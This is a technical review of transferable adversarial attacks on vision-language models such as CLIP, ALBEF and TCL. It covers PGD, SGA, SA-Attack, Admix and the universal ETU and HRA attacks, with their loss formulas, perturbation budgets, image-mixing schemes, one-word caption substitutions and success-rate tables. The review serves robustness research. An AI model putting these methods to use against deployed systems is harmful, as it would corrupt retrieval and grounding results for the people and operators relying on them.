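# Image mixing and trajectory sampling in transferable attacks on vision-language models

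## Models, tasks and how attack success is counted

An adversarial image contains a small, calculated change, usually too faint for a person to notice, that causes a machine-learning model to make a mistake. Vision-language models, which relate images to text, are as vulnerable to these images as older image classifiers. Calculating the change normally requires the model's gradients, which show how to adjust each pixel to make the output worse. An attacker without access to a model's weights can't compute its gradients, but can create the image using a different model and try it on the first one. Researchers call the model that supplies the gradients the source model (or surrogate) and the model that receives the finished image the target model. The attack transfers if the image also causes an error in the target model. Papers also call a test on the source model "white-box" and a test on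 any other model "black-box".

Attacks transfer poorly between vision-language models by default. Two groups of methods try to improve transfer. One blends the image with other images, or with crops of itself, while computing the perturbation. The other takes gradients at points between the clean image and the successive images the attack produces. Nearly all the evidence for both comes from the same few models, two datasets and one scoring rule.

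### Aligned and fused models

The models in these experiments are vision-language pretraining (VLP) models, which learn from large collections of image-caption pairs and are then used for retrieval, captioning or grounding (finding the region of a picture that a phrase describes). Zhang, Yi and Sang (*Towards Adversarial Attack on Vision-Language Pre-training Models*, 2022) sorted them into "aligned" and "fused" models, and later papers have kept these labels.

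CLIP is the standard aligned model. One encoder turns the image into an embedding, a list of numbers, and a second does the same for the text. Training raises the similarity of matched pairs and lowers that of unmatched ones, as *Efficient and Effective Universal Adversarial Attack against Vision-Language Pre-training Models* (2024) describes. CLIP only compares the two finished embeddings and has no component that processes image and text together. The experiments use two versions of CLIP, one whose image encoder is a vision transformer (ViT-B/16, which cuts the image into patches) and one whose image encoder is a convolutional network (ResNet-101).

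ALBEF and TCL are fused models. They also have an image encoder and a text encoder, and they add a third network, the joint encoder, which combines the two embeddings into one. Both models use a 12-layer ViT-B/16 for images, a 6-layer transformer for text and another 6-layer transformer as the joint encoder, but they differ in their training objectives.

This difference in design shows up in how the models rank matches. CLIP computes the similarity between the query and every candidate and sorts the list. ALBEF and TCL begin the same way, but keep only the best N candidates. The joint encoder then gives each shortlisted pair a matching score, and that score sets the final order. (Scoring every pair jointly would mean about five million passes for 1,000 images and 5,000 captions.)

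An attacker can exploit the shortlist by moving the altered image's embedding far enough that the right caption never reaches the joint encoder, however accurate that encoder is. Zhang and colleagues compared attacks on ALBEF's image encoder and joint encoder, using Flickr30K photographs and changing only the image. Attacking the image encoder's full output succeeded on 59.2% of image-to-text queries, and attacking the joint encoder's full output succeeded on 60.0%. They attributed the similar rates to retrieval using both outputs. This result is convenient for transfer research because CLIP has no joint encoder to attack.

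### Retrieval in two directions

Image-text retrieval includes text retrieval (image-to-text), where the model ranks captions for a query image, and image retrieval (text-to-image), where it ranks images for a query caption. Flickr30K contains 31,783 images with five captions each, and MSCOCO contains 123,287 with about five each. The usual test sets are smaller, with 1,000 images for Flickr30K and 5,000 for MSCOCO. *Boosting Transferability in Vision-Language Attacks via Diversification along the Intersection Region* (Gao, Jia and colleagues, 2024) uses these sizes.

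On Flickr30K, an image query searches about 5,000 captions, five of them correct, while a caption query searches 1,000 images, one of them correct. An attack on text retrieval has to push all five correct captions out of the top results, which is probably one reason success rates tend to be lower for text retrieval than for image retrieval.

ALBEF and TCL also take larger images (384 × 384 pixels) than CLIP (224 × 224), so *Set-level Guidance Attack* (Lu, Wang and colleagues, 2023) shrinks adversarial images from ALBEF before testing them on CLIP. Shrinking averages neighbouring pixels and may weaken a finely tuned perturbation, so resizing alone could cause some of the drop in attack success from ALBEF to CLIP.

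### Projected gradient descent on one image-caption pair

Almost every attack in this literature is a variation on projected gradient descent (PGD). Take an image v with its caption t. Write F_I for the source model's image encoder, F_T for its text encoder and v′ for the adversarial image. The attack needs a loss J that grows as image and caption drift apart, and a common choice is the negative cosine similarity of the two embeddings:

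J(v′, t) = − F_I(v′) · F_T(t) / ( ‖F_I(v′)‖ ‖F_T(t)‖ )

The value is −1 when the embeddings point the same way and rises as they separate. From the current image v′ᵢ, each step computes

v′ᵢ₊₁ = clip( v′ᵢ + α · sign(∇J(v′ᵢ, t)) )

The gradient ∇J has one entry for every colour value in the image. The sign function throws away the size of each entry and keeps only its direction, so every value with a nonzero gradient moves up or down by exactly the step size α. Clipping then pulls back any value that has strayed further from the clean image than the perturbation budget allows, or that has left the valid range of brightness. (Gao and colleagues divide the gradient by its length before taking the sign. This changes nothing, because dividing by a positive number leaves every sign as it was.)

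Attacks commonly use a budget of 8/255 and 10 steps of 2/255 each. The budget means that, on the usual scale from 0 to 255, no colour value may end up more than 8 levels from its value in the clean image, about 3% of the range. Suppose one value is 100 in the clean image, so it must stay between 92 and 108. Gao and colleagues start from the image plus random noise. If the noise raises this value to 105, three steps might go as follows.

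| Step | Value before | Sign of gradient | After moving by 2 | After clipping |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 105 | + | 107 | 107 |
| 2 | 107 | + | 109 | 108 |
| 3 | 108 | − | 106 | 106 |

In the second step the value reaches the edge of the budget. In the third the gradient has changed sign, because all the other pixels have changed too and the best direction for this value is now down. Ten steps of 2 could move a value by 20 levels, but the budget is 8. A value that starts from the clean image and whose gradient never changes sign therefore reaches the edge by the fourth step and stays there. The sequence of images from first to last is the adversarial trajectory.

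The loss above uses the caption, but the attacks labelled "PGD" in published comparisons generally do not. Zhang and colleagues perturb the image to move its embedding away from that of the clean image, without using text. The PGD figures in Lu and colleagues' main comparison are identical to those for this caption-free attack in their appendix. The PGD baseline is therefore a little weaker in design than the methods it is compared with, because those methods use the caption that the image should be moved away from.

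### The one-word caption attack

Most of these attacks also alter the text, using BERT-Attack. It uses the language model BERT to propose substitutes for a word in the caption and keeps the one that most weakens the match between caption and image. The usual limits are one changed word per caption and ten candidate words.

Papers define damage differently. When Zhang and colleagues attack the text encoder alone, they choose the substitute word that moves the text embedding furthest from the original. Lu and colleagues choose the word that puts the caption furthest from the adversarial image, so the choice depends on the finished image. Running PGD and BERT-Attack side by side with no such exchange is called Sep-Attack (for "separate").

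In either case, the attack alters both the query and the candidates, and the published success rate measures only the combined effect of the two changes.

### What the success rate counts

Attack success rate is the percentage of attacked examples whose correct match is missing from the top k results. R@1 means k = 1, and papers also report R@5 and R@10. The label comes from "recall at k", where a higher score means the model did better, but in attack results a higher score means the attack did better. R@1 is the easiest for the attacker because the correct match only has to drop from first place to second.

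Lu and colleagues define the attack success rate as the percentage of attacks that produce successful adversarial examples. They do not say whether an attack counts as successful when the model already ranked a wrong caption first for the clean image, which affects how to read every table. Most likely, they first excluded the images each model got wrong when clean. If all 1,000 Flickr30K test images were counted, every text-retrieval rate would be a multiple of 0.1%. Instead, their PGD images from ALBEF, at a budget of 2/255, score 52.45% on ALBEF, 3.06% on TCL and 8.96% on CLIP with a vision transformer. Those rates match 503 out of 959, 29 out of 949 and 73 out of 815, and the other R@1 rates for the same models fit the same three totals. The exclusion is inferred from this arithmetic, but the totals would be hard to explain otherwise.

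If it is right, the rates leave out errors the model would have made without the attack, which is sensible. Each target model would then have its own set of test images. One image changes the rate on CLIP by 0.12 percentage points, and Lu and colleagues report run-to-run variation of up to about one point for their own method, an attack that computes gradients on resized copies of the image. A gap of half a point between two methods is therefore very weak evidence that one is better.

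Comparing across papers is even riskier. Zhang and colleagues report text-retrieval rates for Flickr30K that are all multiples of 0.1%, so they apparently divided by all 1,000 images. They report 48.7% for nominally the same image-only attack on ALBEF, also at 2/255, compared with the 52.45% above. The counting rule may explain some of that gap.

### The transfer gap, in one case

Gao and colleagues ran PGD on ALBEF with the common setting of 8/255 and tested the resulting images on Flickr30K text retrieval. The attack succeeded on 93.74% of queries on ALBEF itself (899 of 959 images), 24.03% on TCL (228 of 949) and 10.67% on CLIP with a vision transformer (87 of 815). The image counts assume that the totals above hold.

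TCL has the same architecture as ALBEF, but their different training is enough to make three quarters of the attacks built on ALBEF fail on TCL. Adversarial images built on TCL transfer somewhat better, succeeding on 35.77% of ALBEF queries. Those built on CLIP's vision transformer rarely succeed on the fused models, with rates of 3.13% on ALBEF and 4.43% on TCL. Transfer is low even between the two versions of CLIP, at 13.03% from the transformer to the convolutional network and 5.4% in the opposite direction.

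The 10.67% success rate on CLIP also overstates how well the attack works. The rate falls to 3.12% at R@5 and 1.02% at R@10, so in most successes the correct caption dropped only a few places. Quadrupling the perturbation budget from 2/255 to 8/255 raised the R@1 rate only from 8.96% to 10.67%. I suspect that the correct caption already led by a narrow margin for many of these images and that almost any disturbance would have displaced it, but testing this would require a control with random noise of the same size.

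The table gives text-retrieval attack success at R@1 on Flickr30K with the changed word included. ALBEF is always the source model. The rows at 2/255 come from Lu and colleagues, and those at 8/255 come from Gao and colleagues. Both papers report the same caption-only figures.

| What the attack changes | ALBEF (source) | TCL | CLIP, transformer | CLIP, convolutional |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Image only, 2/255 | 52.45 | 3.06 | 8.96 | 10.34 |
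| Image only, 8/255 | 93.74 | 24.03 | 10.67 | 14.05 |
| One word of the caption only | 11.57 | 12.64 | 29.33 | 32.69 |
| Both separately, 2/255 | 65.69 | 17.60 | 31.17 | 32.82 |
| Both separately, 8/255 | 95.72 | 39.30 | 34.11 | 35.76 |

On ALBEF, the image perturbation accounts for nearly all of the attack's success. On CLIP, the text change accounts for most of it. Changing one word succeeds on 29.33% of queries with no image perturbation, and adding an image attack at the full 8/255 raises the total to only 34.11%.

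The word attack also depends little on its source model. Against the transformer version of CLIP, words chosen with that same model succeed on 28.34% of queries, slightly less than the 29.33% for words chosen with ALBEF. A swapped word probably removes information that any model would need, whereas a pixel pattern exploits one network's gradients. When an attack changes both the image and the caption, a success rate of around 30% on CLIP can therefore come almost entirely from the caption, so it is weak evidence that the image transferred.

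## Resizing the adversarial image as the baseline

PGD computes its gradient on the unaltered current adversarial image. Input diversity is a simple way to improve transfer by computing the gradient on altered copies of that image instead. In its basic form, the attack resizes, pads or otherwise transforms the current adversarial image, computes the loss on the copies and passes the gradient back through the transformation to the pixels of the untransformed image. It then takes the usual signed step and discards the copies. No other image is used to compute the gradient, and the clean image only sets the centre of the perturbation budget.

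The reasoning is similar to that for augmenting training data. A perturbation may depend on incidental details of the source model, such as where an edge falls in its grid of patches. Another model is unlikely to share those details. A perturbation that has to work on several versions of the image can rely less on such details.

### DIM and SIM

Xie and colleagues introduced input diversity (DIM) in 2019 for attacks on image classifiers. He, Jia and colleagues (2023) describe it in *SA-Attack* as randomly resizing and padding the input with a certain probability, so some steps use a resized copy and others use the image itself.

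SIM, from Lin and colleagues, relies on what they call the scale invariance of neural networks. "Scale" here refers to pixel values, so SIM makes darker copies of the image at the same size and combines their gradients. Lu and colleagues cite this property to justify resizing the image, which is a different operation and closer to DIM. The support for resizing comes instead from the measurements below.

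They also added DIM to two older attacks, with ALBEF as the source model and Flickr30K text retrieval as the task. One was Co-Attack, which perturbs the image and caption together but uses only one image-caption pair. DIM raised its success rate on TCL from 15.21% to 22.23%, and on the two versions of CLIP by about two points each. The rate on ALBEF itself fell from 77.16% to 47.03%.

The other was Sep-Attack, which DIM appeared to weaken. With DIM, the rate on the transformer version of CLIP fell from 31.17% to 24.17%, below the 29.33% for changing one word and leaving the image alone. An image perturbation of 2/255 is unlikely to cancel the effect of a changed word. Two unrelated image methods in the same comparison also scored between 22% and 24%. A weaker caption attack in the appendix, which chooses the word using a different part of the text encoder's output, scores 23.31% by itself.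 The runs with DIM may have used that caption attack, in which case the drop is weak evidence about DIM's effect.

### The Set-level Guidance Attack

Lu and colleagues developed the Set-level Guidance Attack (SGA) after studying why attacks failed to transfer. Co-Attack pushes an image away from only one of its correct captions. Lu and colleagues found that when this worked on ALBEF, it also worked against the same caption on TCL 40.51% of the time. Yet only 15.21% of the attacks on TCL succeeded, because another correct caption could still rank first. SGA therefore uses all the correct captions, along with several sizes of the image.

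The attack alters text, then the image, then text again:

1. It changes one word in each caption, choosing the word that moves the caption furthest from the clean image.
2. It perturbs the image over ten steps, pushing it away from all the altered captions at once.
3. It returns to the original caption and picks the one-word change that moves it furthest from the finished adversarial image.

For the second stage, write g(v′, s) for the adversarial image resized by a factor s, and t′ₘ for the m-th altered caption. The scales are 0.50, 0.75, 1.00, 1.25 and 1.50. With J as the negative cosine similarity defined earlier, the loss is

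L(v′) = Σₘ Σₛ J( g(v′, s), t′ₘ )

The step is the same as in PGD, with L in place of J.

With five captions and five scales, the loss adds up 25 similarities. The image encoder processes only five images per step, because the caption embeddings stay fixed during this stage.

The attack adds the gradients before it takes the sign, so a copy with a large gradient can outweigh several with small ones. Suppose the gradients for one colour value are +5, +2, −3, −1 and −1, from the smallest copy to the largest. The sum is +2, so the value goes up by one step. PGD would have used only the image at its original size, which has a gradient of −3, and moved the value down.

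The copies also contain random noise with a standard deviation of 0.05. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, that is about 13 levels out of 255, far more than the budget of 2 levels in Lu and colleagues' experiments. The noise doesn't break the budget because it isn't added to the finished image.

The SGA paper's pseudocode resizes the clean image, but its equation resizes the adversarial image. The equation must be right, since resized copies of the clean image would give the same loss whatever the perturbation. Gao et al. and He et al. also describe SGA as resizing the adversarial image.

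The order of the stages matters little. Starting with the image and attacking it again at the end gave 45.84% on TCL, compared with 45.42% for the standard order, a difference within run-to-run variation. Adding another round on the image and the text raised the rate to 48.37% but doubled the computation.

### What the resized copies add

To isolate the effect of resizing, Gao and colleagues ran SGA from ALBEF with and without the resized copies. These are the attack success rates at R@1.

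| Target model | Text retrieval, without copies | Text retrieval, with copies | Image retrieval, without copies | Image retrieval, with copies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ALBEF (source) | 99.9 | 99.9 | 99.95 | 99.98 |
| TCL | 70.07 | 87.88 | 71.67 | 88.05 |
| CLIP, transformer | 30.55 | 36.69 | 39.88 | 46.78 |
| CLIP, convolutional | 32.31 | 39.59 | 42.54 | 49.78 |

They don't name the dataset beside these figures, but the text-retrieval rates fit the Flickr30K totals worked out earlier. The rates correspond to 665 and 834 of 949 images on TCL, and to 249 and 299 of 815 on the transformer version of CLIP. They state a budget of 8/255.

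Resizing helps far more on TCL, which has the same architecture as ALBEF, than on either version of CLIP. With resizing, the number of images that failed to fool the model fell from 284 to 115 on TCL, but only from 566 to 516 on the transformer version of CLIP.

On the transformer version, changing the word alone succeeds in 29.33% of attacks. Adding the image perturbation raises this by only about one percentage point without resized copies and about seven with them. Even with this improvement, almost two thirds of the attacks still fail.

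A shared type of image encoder doesn't explain the pattern, because the transformer version of CLIP gains slightly less from resizing than the convolutional one. Image size doesn't seem to explain it either. CLIP receives ALBEF's adversarial images at 0.58 (224/384) of their original width, a scale between two that SGA uses. If shrinking were the main obstacle, computing gradients on shrunken copies should have helped more than it did.

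Lu and colleagues ran a finer test at the smaller budget of 2/255, again on Flickr30K text retrieval from ALBEF to TCL.

| Scales used | Attack success on TCL, R@1 |
|---|---|
| 1.00 only | 34.04 |
| 0.75 to 1.25 (three) | 44.57 |
| 0.50 to 1.50 (five) | 45.94 |
| 0.25 to 1.75 (seven) | 44.15 |

Adding two extra sizes gives almost all of the benefit. Going from three scales to five changes the results by about as much as they vary between runs, and seven scales do slightly worse than five.

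Adding captions follows a similar pattern. With all five scales, one caption gives 40.04%, two give 45.52%, and more add almost nothing.

In these tests, resizing accounts for about 12 of the roughly 31 points by which five-scale SGA beats Co-Attack on TCL. At a single scale, SGA reaches 34.04%, more than twice Co-Attack's 15.21%. A later method that beats SGA has therefore beaten resizing combined with several captions, a stronger baseline than resizing alone.

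The weak transfer to CLIP partly depends on the dataset. On Flickr30K text retrieval at 2/255, SGA from ALBEF beats Sep-Attack by only 2.2 points on the transformer version of CLIP (33.38% and 31.17%). In image retrieval, it does slightly worse than Sep-Attack (44.16% and 45.23%). On MSCOCO text retrieval, SGA reaches 57.06% and Sep-Attack 44.03%. The two datasets differ in both captions and image sizes, so comparing them can't show how much of the 13-point gain is due to resizing.

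### SA-Attack

He and colleagues argued that SGA varies its inputs too little. SGA resizes the image but doesn't vary its structure or the captions' wording. Their method, SA-Attack, keeps SGA's three stages and augments both the original and the adversarial inputs.

The first stage produces an altered caption, as in SGA. Before the second stage, the attack makes four variants each of the original and altered captions by replacing words with synonyms or by inserting, swapping or deleting words at random. The second stage perturbs the image to move it away from the original caption and all eight variants, using SGA's resized copies to compute the gradient. Before the third stage, the attack makes four variants each of the clean and adversarial images by cutting them into blocks and transforming each block at random. The third stage moves the final caption away from the clean image and these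 eight variants.

The augmented clean images therefore affect only which word the attack changes. The attack still derives the image perturbation entirely from resized copies of the adversarial image, as in SGA, but it now pushes the image away from more captions.

He and colleagues compared the two methods at 2/255. The table gives text-retrieval success at R@1 on Flickr30K for several pairs of models.

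| Source → target | SGA | SA-Attack |
|---|---|---|
| ALBEF → TCL | 46.05 | 48.16 |
| ALBEF → CLIP, transformer | 32.88 | 35.34 |
| ALBEF → CLIP, convolutional | 36.40 | 37.93 |
| TCL → ALBEF | 49.74 | 50.78 |
| CLIP, transformer → ALBEF | 13.03 | 14.39 |
| CLIP, transformer → CLIP, convolutional | 39.59 | 45.72 |
| CLIP, convolutional → TCL | 14.01 | 14.12 |

Across the twelve pairs of different models, the average gain is about 2 points on Flickr30K and 2.4 on MSCOCO. Many of the individual gains are small enough that SGA's run-to-run variation could explain them. But all 24 differences favour SA-Attack, so a small improvement is probably real. The gains are clearest in transfer from the transformer to the convolutional version of CLIP, at 6.1 points on Flickr30K and 5.7 on MSCOCO.

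It is hard to tell which addition produced the gain over SGA. He et al. varied the number of augmented images and captions from 4 to 12 and found differences of around 2 points with no steady trend. They didn't report a run with either kind of augmentation switched off. Since the method changes the captions in the second stage and the images only in the third, that gain isn't evidence that more varied images produce a more transferable image perturbation.

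### Copies of a single image

Gao and colleagues think SGA still overfits the source model because all five of its copies are versions of the current adversarial image. By the seventh step, for example, every copy contains the changes from the previous six steps, which resizing can blur but not remove.

The scale test is consistent with this, since extending the range from five sizes to seven did not improve results. More varied gradients would have to come from other images. Admix, another method from image classification, adds a small portion of other images to the one under attack. Gao and colleagues instead use the clean image, which the source model's gradients have not altered.

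## Blending the image with other images and with crops of itself

Image mixing computes the gradient on a blend, where part of each pixel's value comes from another photograph or from a different part of the same one, whereas a resized copy still shows the same picture. As with resized copies, the attack discards the blend after each step, so the finished adversarial image has no visible trace of the other photograph.

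The idea comes from training image classifiers. A common technique called mixup blends two training images and their labels in the same proportion, which tends to make the classifier more accurate on new images.

### Admix

*Admix* (Wang, He and colleagues, 2021) tested mixup in attacks on image classifiers and found that it hardly improved transfer. With Inception-v3 as the source model, the success rate on the source fell from 100% to 71.8%. On three other ordinary classifiers, the rate changed by between −1.3 and +3.3 percentage points.

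They suggested two causes. Mixup treats the two images as equally important, so a large part of the gradient may relate to the added image. It also blends the labels, so part of each step pushes away from the added image's label, which is unrelated to the image under attack.

Admix gives the added image a small weight and leaves the label alone. Write v′ for the current adversarial image and u for a photograph from another category. The blend is

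ṽ = γ · (v′ + η · u)

The weight η is 0.2, and γ sets the brightness to 1, 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 or 1/16. Admix takes the use of darker copies from SIM and is identical to SIM when η = 0. If a colour value is 100 in v′ and 200 in u, the blend has 100 + 0.2 × 200 = 140 at full brightness, and 70, 35, 17.5 and 8.75 in the darker copies. Each step uses three added photographs at five brightness levels and averages the fifteen gradients. The loss always uses the label of the image under attack.

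Wang and colleagues also tested Admix's two changes to mixup separately. Keeping the original label improved transfer. Giving the added image a small weight while still blending the labels improved it more, and Admix, which makes both changes, did best. The small weight therefore seems to matter more than the unchanged label. Transfer rose quickly as this weight, η, increased from zero, and generally peaked at about 0.2.

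Admix also beat input diversity (DIM). For images made on Inception-v3 and tested on Inception-v4, the success rate was 64.3% for DIM, 69.4% for SIM and 82.6% for Admix. Adding DIM's random resizing raised SIM to 85.0% and Admix to 90.5%. Admix's lead over SIM shrank from 13.2 points to 5.5, but SIM also had fewer failures left to remove. Admix removed 43% of them without resizing and 37% with it, so the added photographs mostly contribute something that resizing doesn't.

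Admix transferred better than SIM even with only one added photograph, when the two methods compute the same number of gradients. Admix usually computes three times as many gradients as SIM, but this difference doesn't fully explain its lead.

Wang and colleagues think that mixing in a little of an image from another category moves the original closer to the classifier's decision boundary, where the gradient points in a more useful direction. They tested this with CutMix, which pastes in a rectangle from another photograph instead of blending the two. CutMix did better than SIM on ordinary classifiers, worse than SIM on classifiers trained to resist attacks, and worse than Admix on both. This only weakly supports the boundary explanation, because CutMix also hides part of the original image, which could itself weaken the attack.

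### When the label is a caption

A retrieval model has no class labels, and the closest equivalent is the caption that the loss pushes the image away from. Leaving the label unchanged therefore means pushing the blended image away from the original image's caption and ignoring the added photograph's caption.

Admix's mixing rule is easy to apply to captioned images, but it suits them less well. Admix picks the added photograph from another category, and image-caption datasets have no categories, so a randomly chosen photograph may partly fit the same caption, for example if both show a dog on a beach.

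Cropping causes a bigger problem, because a crop may match only a small part of a caption. The label "motorcycle" fits almost any crop that shows part of a motorcycle, but a caption might mention a man, his red helmet, his moped and the dirt road he is on. A crop that shows only the road matches just the last of these. Pushing that crop away from the caption probably gives less useful information than pushing away the whole image, because the crop already matches the caption poorly.

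An attack can work without captions by pushing the embedding of the blended image away from that of the clean image. The next attack uses both the captions and the clean image's embedding as targets, and adds a third target for the crops.

### ScMix and the universal attack ETU

*Universal Adversarial Perturbations for Vision-Language Pre-trained Models* (Zhang, Huang and Bai, 2024) introduced ETU (Effective and Transferable Universal Adversarial Attack), whose mixing method is called ScMix. Zhang, Huang and Bai are a different group from Zhang, Yi and Sang.

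ETU makes a universal perturbation, a single pattern that the attacker adds unchanged to every image. The attack learns the pattern from a whole dataset, and applying it to a new image takes no further optimisation, but the pattern can't exploit the details of any particular image. ETU changes no words in the captions, so its success rates measure the effect of the image perturbation alone.

ScMix builds each blend from a clean image v in three steps:

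1. It crops two random regions of v and enlarges both to full size, giving v₁ and v₂.
2. It draws a weight from a Beta(4, 4) distribution, which gives values between 0 and 1 and favours those near one half. It takes whichever is larger, the weight or one minus the weight, and calls the result η. The "self-mix" is v̂ = η · v₁ + (1 − η) · v₂.
3. It picks another image u from the same batch and computes the "cross-mix" ṽ = 0.8 · v̂ + 0.2 · u.

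Suppose the two crops have the values 120 and 80 at one position, and η is 0.7. Self-mixing gives 0.7 × 120 + 0.3 × 80 = 108. If the other image has the value 200 there, cross-mixing gives 0.8 × 108 + 0.2 × 200 = 126.4. The first crop supplies 56% of the blend, the second 24% and the other image 20%. Since η averages about 0.64, the second crop usually has slightly more weight than in this example.

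ETU then adds the perturbation to the blend. Its budget is 12/255, so the value in the example ends up between 114.4 and 138.4. In Admix, the perturbation is already in the image before blending, so darkening the copies also weakens it.

The attack also has a local step, which Zhang and colleagues call local utility reinforcement. It crops a random region of the perturbation and stretches that region to the size of the whole image. This isn't mixing, because it doesn't change the photograph. The step is meant to make each part of the perturbation work by itself. Zhang and colleagues cite earlier research that linked weaker interactions between the parts of a perturbation to better transfer.

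Write δ for the perturbation, A(δ) for a stretched crop of it, and D for the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how much two distributions differ. F_I and F_T are the image and text encoders, as before. The attack maximises the sum of three terms:

L₁ = Σ [ D(F_I(v + δ), F_I(v)) + D(F_I(v + δ), F_T(t)) ]

L₂ = Σ [ D(F_I(v + A(δ)), F_I(v)) + D(F_I(v + A(δ)), F_T(t)) ]

L₃ = Σ [ D(F_I(ṽ + A(δ)), p) + D(F_I(ṽ + A(δ)), F_I(v)) + D(F_I(ṽ + A(δ)), F_T(t)) ]

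The first term pushes the perturbed image away from the clean image and its caption. The second does the same with a stretched crop of the perturbation. The third uses the blend and adds the target p = η · F_I(v₁) + (1 − η) · F_I(v₂), a weighted average of the two crops' embeddings.

ETU blends the targets for the crops, as mixup does, and gives the other photograph no target, as Admix does.

### Mixing compared with resizing inside ETU

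Zhang and colleagues compared ScMix with other augmentations by substituting each one for it. They made each perturbation on Flickr30K with the ViT-B/16 version of CLIP and tested it on MSCOCO. The targets were a convolutional CLIP (ResNet-50) and a transformer CLIP that cuts the image into larger patches (ViT-B/32). The table gives text-retrieval success at R@1. Its first row comes from another experiment in the same paper and shows the attack with the local step but no augmentation.

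| Augmentation | CLIP ResNet-50 | CLIP ViT-B/32 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 71.27 | 43.49 |
| Scaling, as in SGA | 68.38 | 39.11 |
| Self-mix only | 73.85 | 42.20 |
| Admix | 75.56 | 44.14 |
| ScMix | 78.55 | 45.14 |

All the mixing methods beat scaling on both targets, but this is only weak evidence that mixing helps, because scaling does worse here than no augmentation. For SGA, by contrast, resized copies clearly improved per-image attacks.

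Compared with no augmentation, Admix raises the attack success rate on ResNet-50 by 4.3 points and ScMix raises it by 7.3. On ViT-B/32, they raise it by only 0.7 and 1.7 points, and self-mixing alone lowers it by 1.3. Mixing in another image helps more than mixing in crops of the same image, and doing both helps most.

The ranking of Admix and ScMix is less certain on ViT-B/32. They differ by one point, or at most 50 of the 5,000 test images, and Zhang and colleagues report no repeated runs.

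### ScMix without the local step

ETU applies ScMix together with the local step. Zhang and colleagues also tried using the blends to optimise the whole perturbation, without stretched crops. The next table gives text-retrieval success at R@1 on Flickr30K, with CLIP ViT-B/16 as the source model. The first column of results is for L₁ alone.

| Target model | L₁ alone | With ScMix | With local step | Full ETU |
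|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP ViT-B/16 (source) | 92.02 | 93.13 | 88.96 | 88.47 |
| CLIP ResNet-50 | 42.53 | 47.25 | 46.74 | 56.83 |
| CLIP ResNet-101 | 35.89 | 41.51 | 37.29 | 52.49 |
| CLIP ViT-B/32 | 21.84 | 20.74 | 22.21 | 22.58 |
| CLIP ViT-L/14 | 20.60 | 19.26 | 16.69 | 20.86 |
| ALBEF | 8.86 | 8.76 | 10.11 | 13.14 |
| TCL | 13.38 | 12.43 | 14.65 | 18.55 |

ScMix alone raises the success rate on the source model and on the two convolutional CLIPs, but lowers it on the other four models. Together with the local step, it raises the rate on ResNet-101 by 16.6 points, more than the 7.0 points that the two add separately. However, full ETU also has an extra loss term that uses more random crops of the perturbation, so some of the gain may come from those crops instead of the mixing.

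Even the full attack barely improves on L₁ for the other transformer versions of CLIP. The gains there are 0.7 and 0.3 points.

Zhang and colleagues attribute the failures on ALBEF and TCL to overfitting. A universal perturbation is already trained on a whole dataset, so adding more inputs may fit it too closely to the source model. They suggest that this overfitting hurts transfer to models with a different training objective, but not to models with the same one, such as other versions of CLIP.

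Some of the figures fit this explanation. With ScMix alone, success on the source model rises from 92.02% to 93.13% while success on ALBEF and TCL falls. Other figures don't fit:

- ScMix alone also lowers text-retrieval success on ViT-B/32 and ViT-L/14, which share CLIP's training objective.
- With ALBEF as the source, it lowers success on TCL from 25.29% to 18.65%, although both are fused models.
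- It also lowers success on ALBEF itself, from 82.33% to 74.87%. Overfitting to the source model should have raised that rate.

The declines on the two transformer CLIPs are weak evidence against the explanation, because they are small and ScMix raises the same models' image-retrieval rates by 1.2 and 5.8 points. The decline on ALBEF itself is much larger and looks more like underfitting, as if the blends made the perturbation harder to learn.

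The ALBEF figures may be wrong, though. Zhang, Bai and Huang (2026), in *Hierarchical Refinement of Universal Multimodal Attacks on Vision-Language Models*, give the same fourteen numbers for a different attack, stochastic gradient aggregation, so at least one of the two rows must be wrong. The 2024 results with TCL as the source show a similar decline on the source model, from 93.68% to 87.67%, in a row that appears to be ScMix alone. The overfitting explanation is therefore doubtful for fused source models, but the evidence against it isn't strong.

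ScMix also adds little in visual grounding. On the RefCOCO+ validation set, L₁ alone lowers ALBEF's accuracy from 51.2% to 49.6%. The local step lowers it to 48.7% and full ETU to 48.5%.

### Budget and test images

ETU's budget of 12/255 is 50% larger than the usual 8/255. In *MAA*, Zhang, Bai and Huang (2025) retested ETU at 4/255 with the same source model. At this budget, ETU was about as effective as ordinary PGD and about half as effective as SGA's image perturbation without any text change. On the ResNet-101 version of CLIP, the three attacks succeeded on 7.79%, 8.94% and 15.33% of text-retrieval queries, respectively. On ViT-L/14, the rates were 8.22%, 7.48% and 15.58%.

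PGD and SGA make a new perturbation for every image, so this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of mixing. It does show that ETU's high rates at 12/255 don't reliably predict its performance at small budgets.

Zhang, Huang and Bai used the standard test sets both to make the perturbations and to measure their success, so the Flickr30K results above show how well a pattern works on the images used to make it. *Sample-agnostic Adversarial Perturbation for Vision-Language Pre-training Models* (2024) describes a stricter design, which makes the universal perturbation from 1,000 training images and tests it on separate ones. The comparison of augmentations also uses separate images, with perturbations made from Flickr30K and tested on MSCOCO.

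A retest by another group supports the general pattern of transfer. In *One Perturbation is Enough* (2024), an ETU perturbation made on a transformer CLIP succeeds on 68% to 71% of queries against a convolutional CLIP, but on only 12% to 14% against TCL. Another universal attack in the paper, which trains a network to generate the perturbation, does better on most targets.

### Mixup and rescaling in a later universal attack

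A second comparison comes from the Hierarchical Refinement Attack (HRA) of 2026, which makes a universal perturbation with a budget of 12/255. HRA smooths each step using the previous gradient and estimates of the next ones, and puts a common trigger word into every caption. It augments images with the strategy from the ETU paper by default, but Zhang and colleagues also tried mixup and SGA-based rescaling in its place.

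The table gives text-retrieval success at R@1 on Flickr30K, again with the ViT-B/16 version of CLIP as the source. The last row shows the result of changing the word without perturbing the image.

| Method | CLIP ResNet-50 | CLIP ResNet-101 | CLIP ViT-B/32 | CLIP ViT-L/14 | ALBEF | TCL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HRA with ScMix | 76.63 | 77.39 | 54.97 | 61.84 | 40.98 | 52.37 |
| HRA with mixup | 71.73 | 74.97 | 54.85 | 61.29 | 40.46 | 51.90 |
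| HRA with rescaling | 64.09 | 68.84 | 52.02 | 49.57 | 37.64 | 50.47 |
| Changed word only | 40.49 | 41.63 | 41.47 | 32.02 | 22.73 | 35.30 |

Both kinds of mixing beat rescaling on every target. ScMix leads mixup by 4.9 and 2.4 points on the convolutional CLIPs, but by 0.6 or less on the other models. The self-mixing that distinguishes ScMix therefore seems to matter mainly for convolutional targets, where ETU also gained most.

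The paper reports no run without augmentation, so the table can't show how much mixing adds by itself. Rescaling may be a weak baseline here too, since scaling did worse than no augmentation in ETU.
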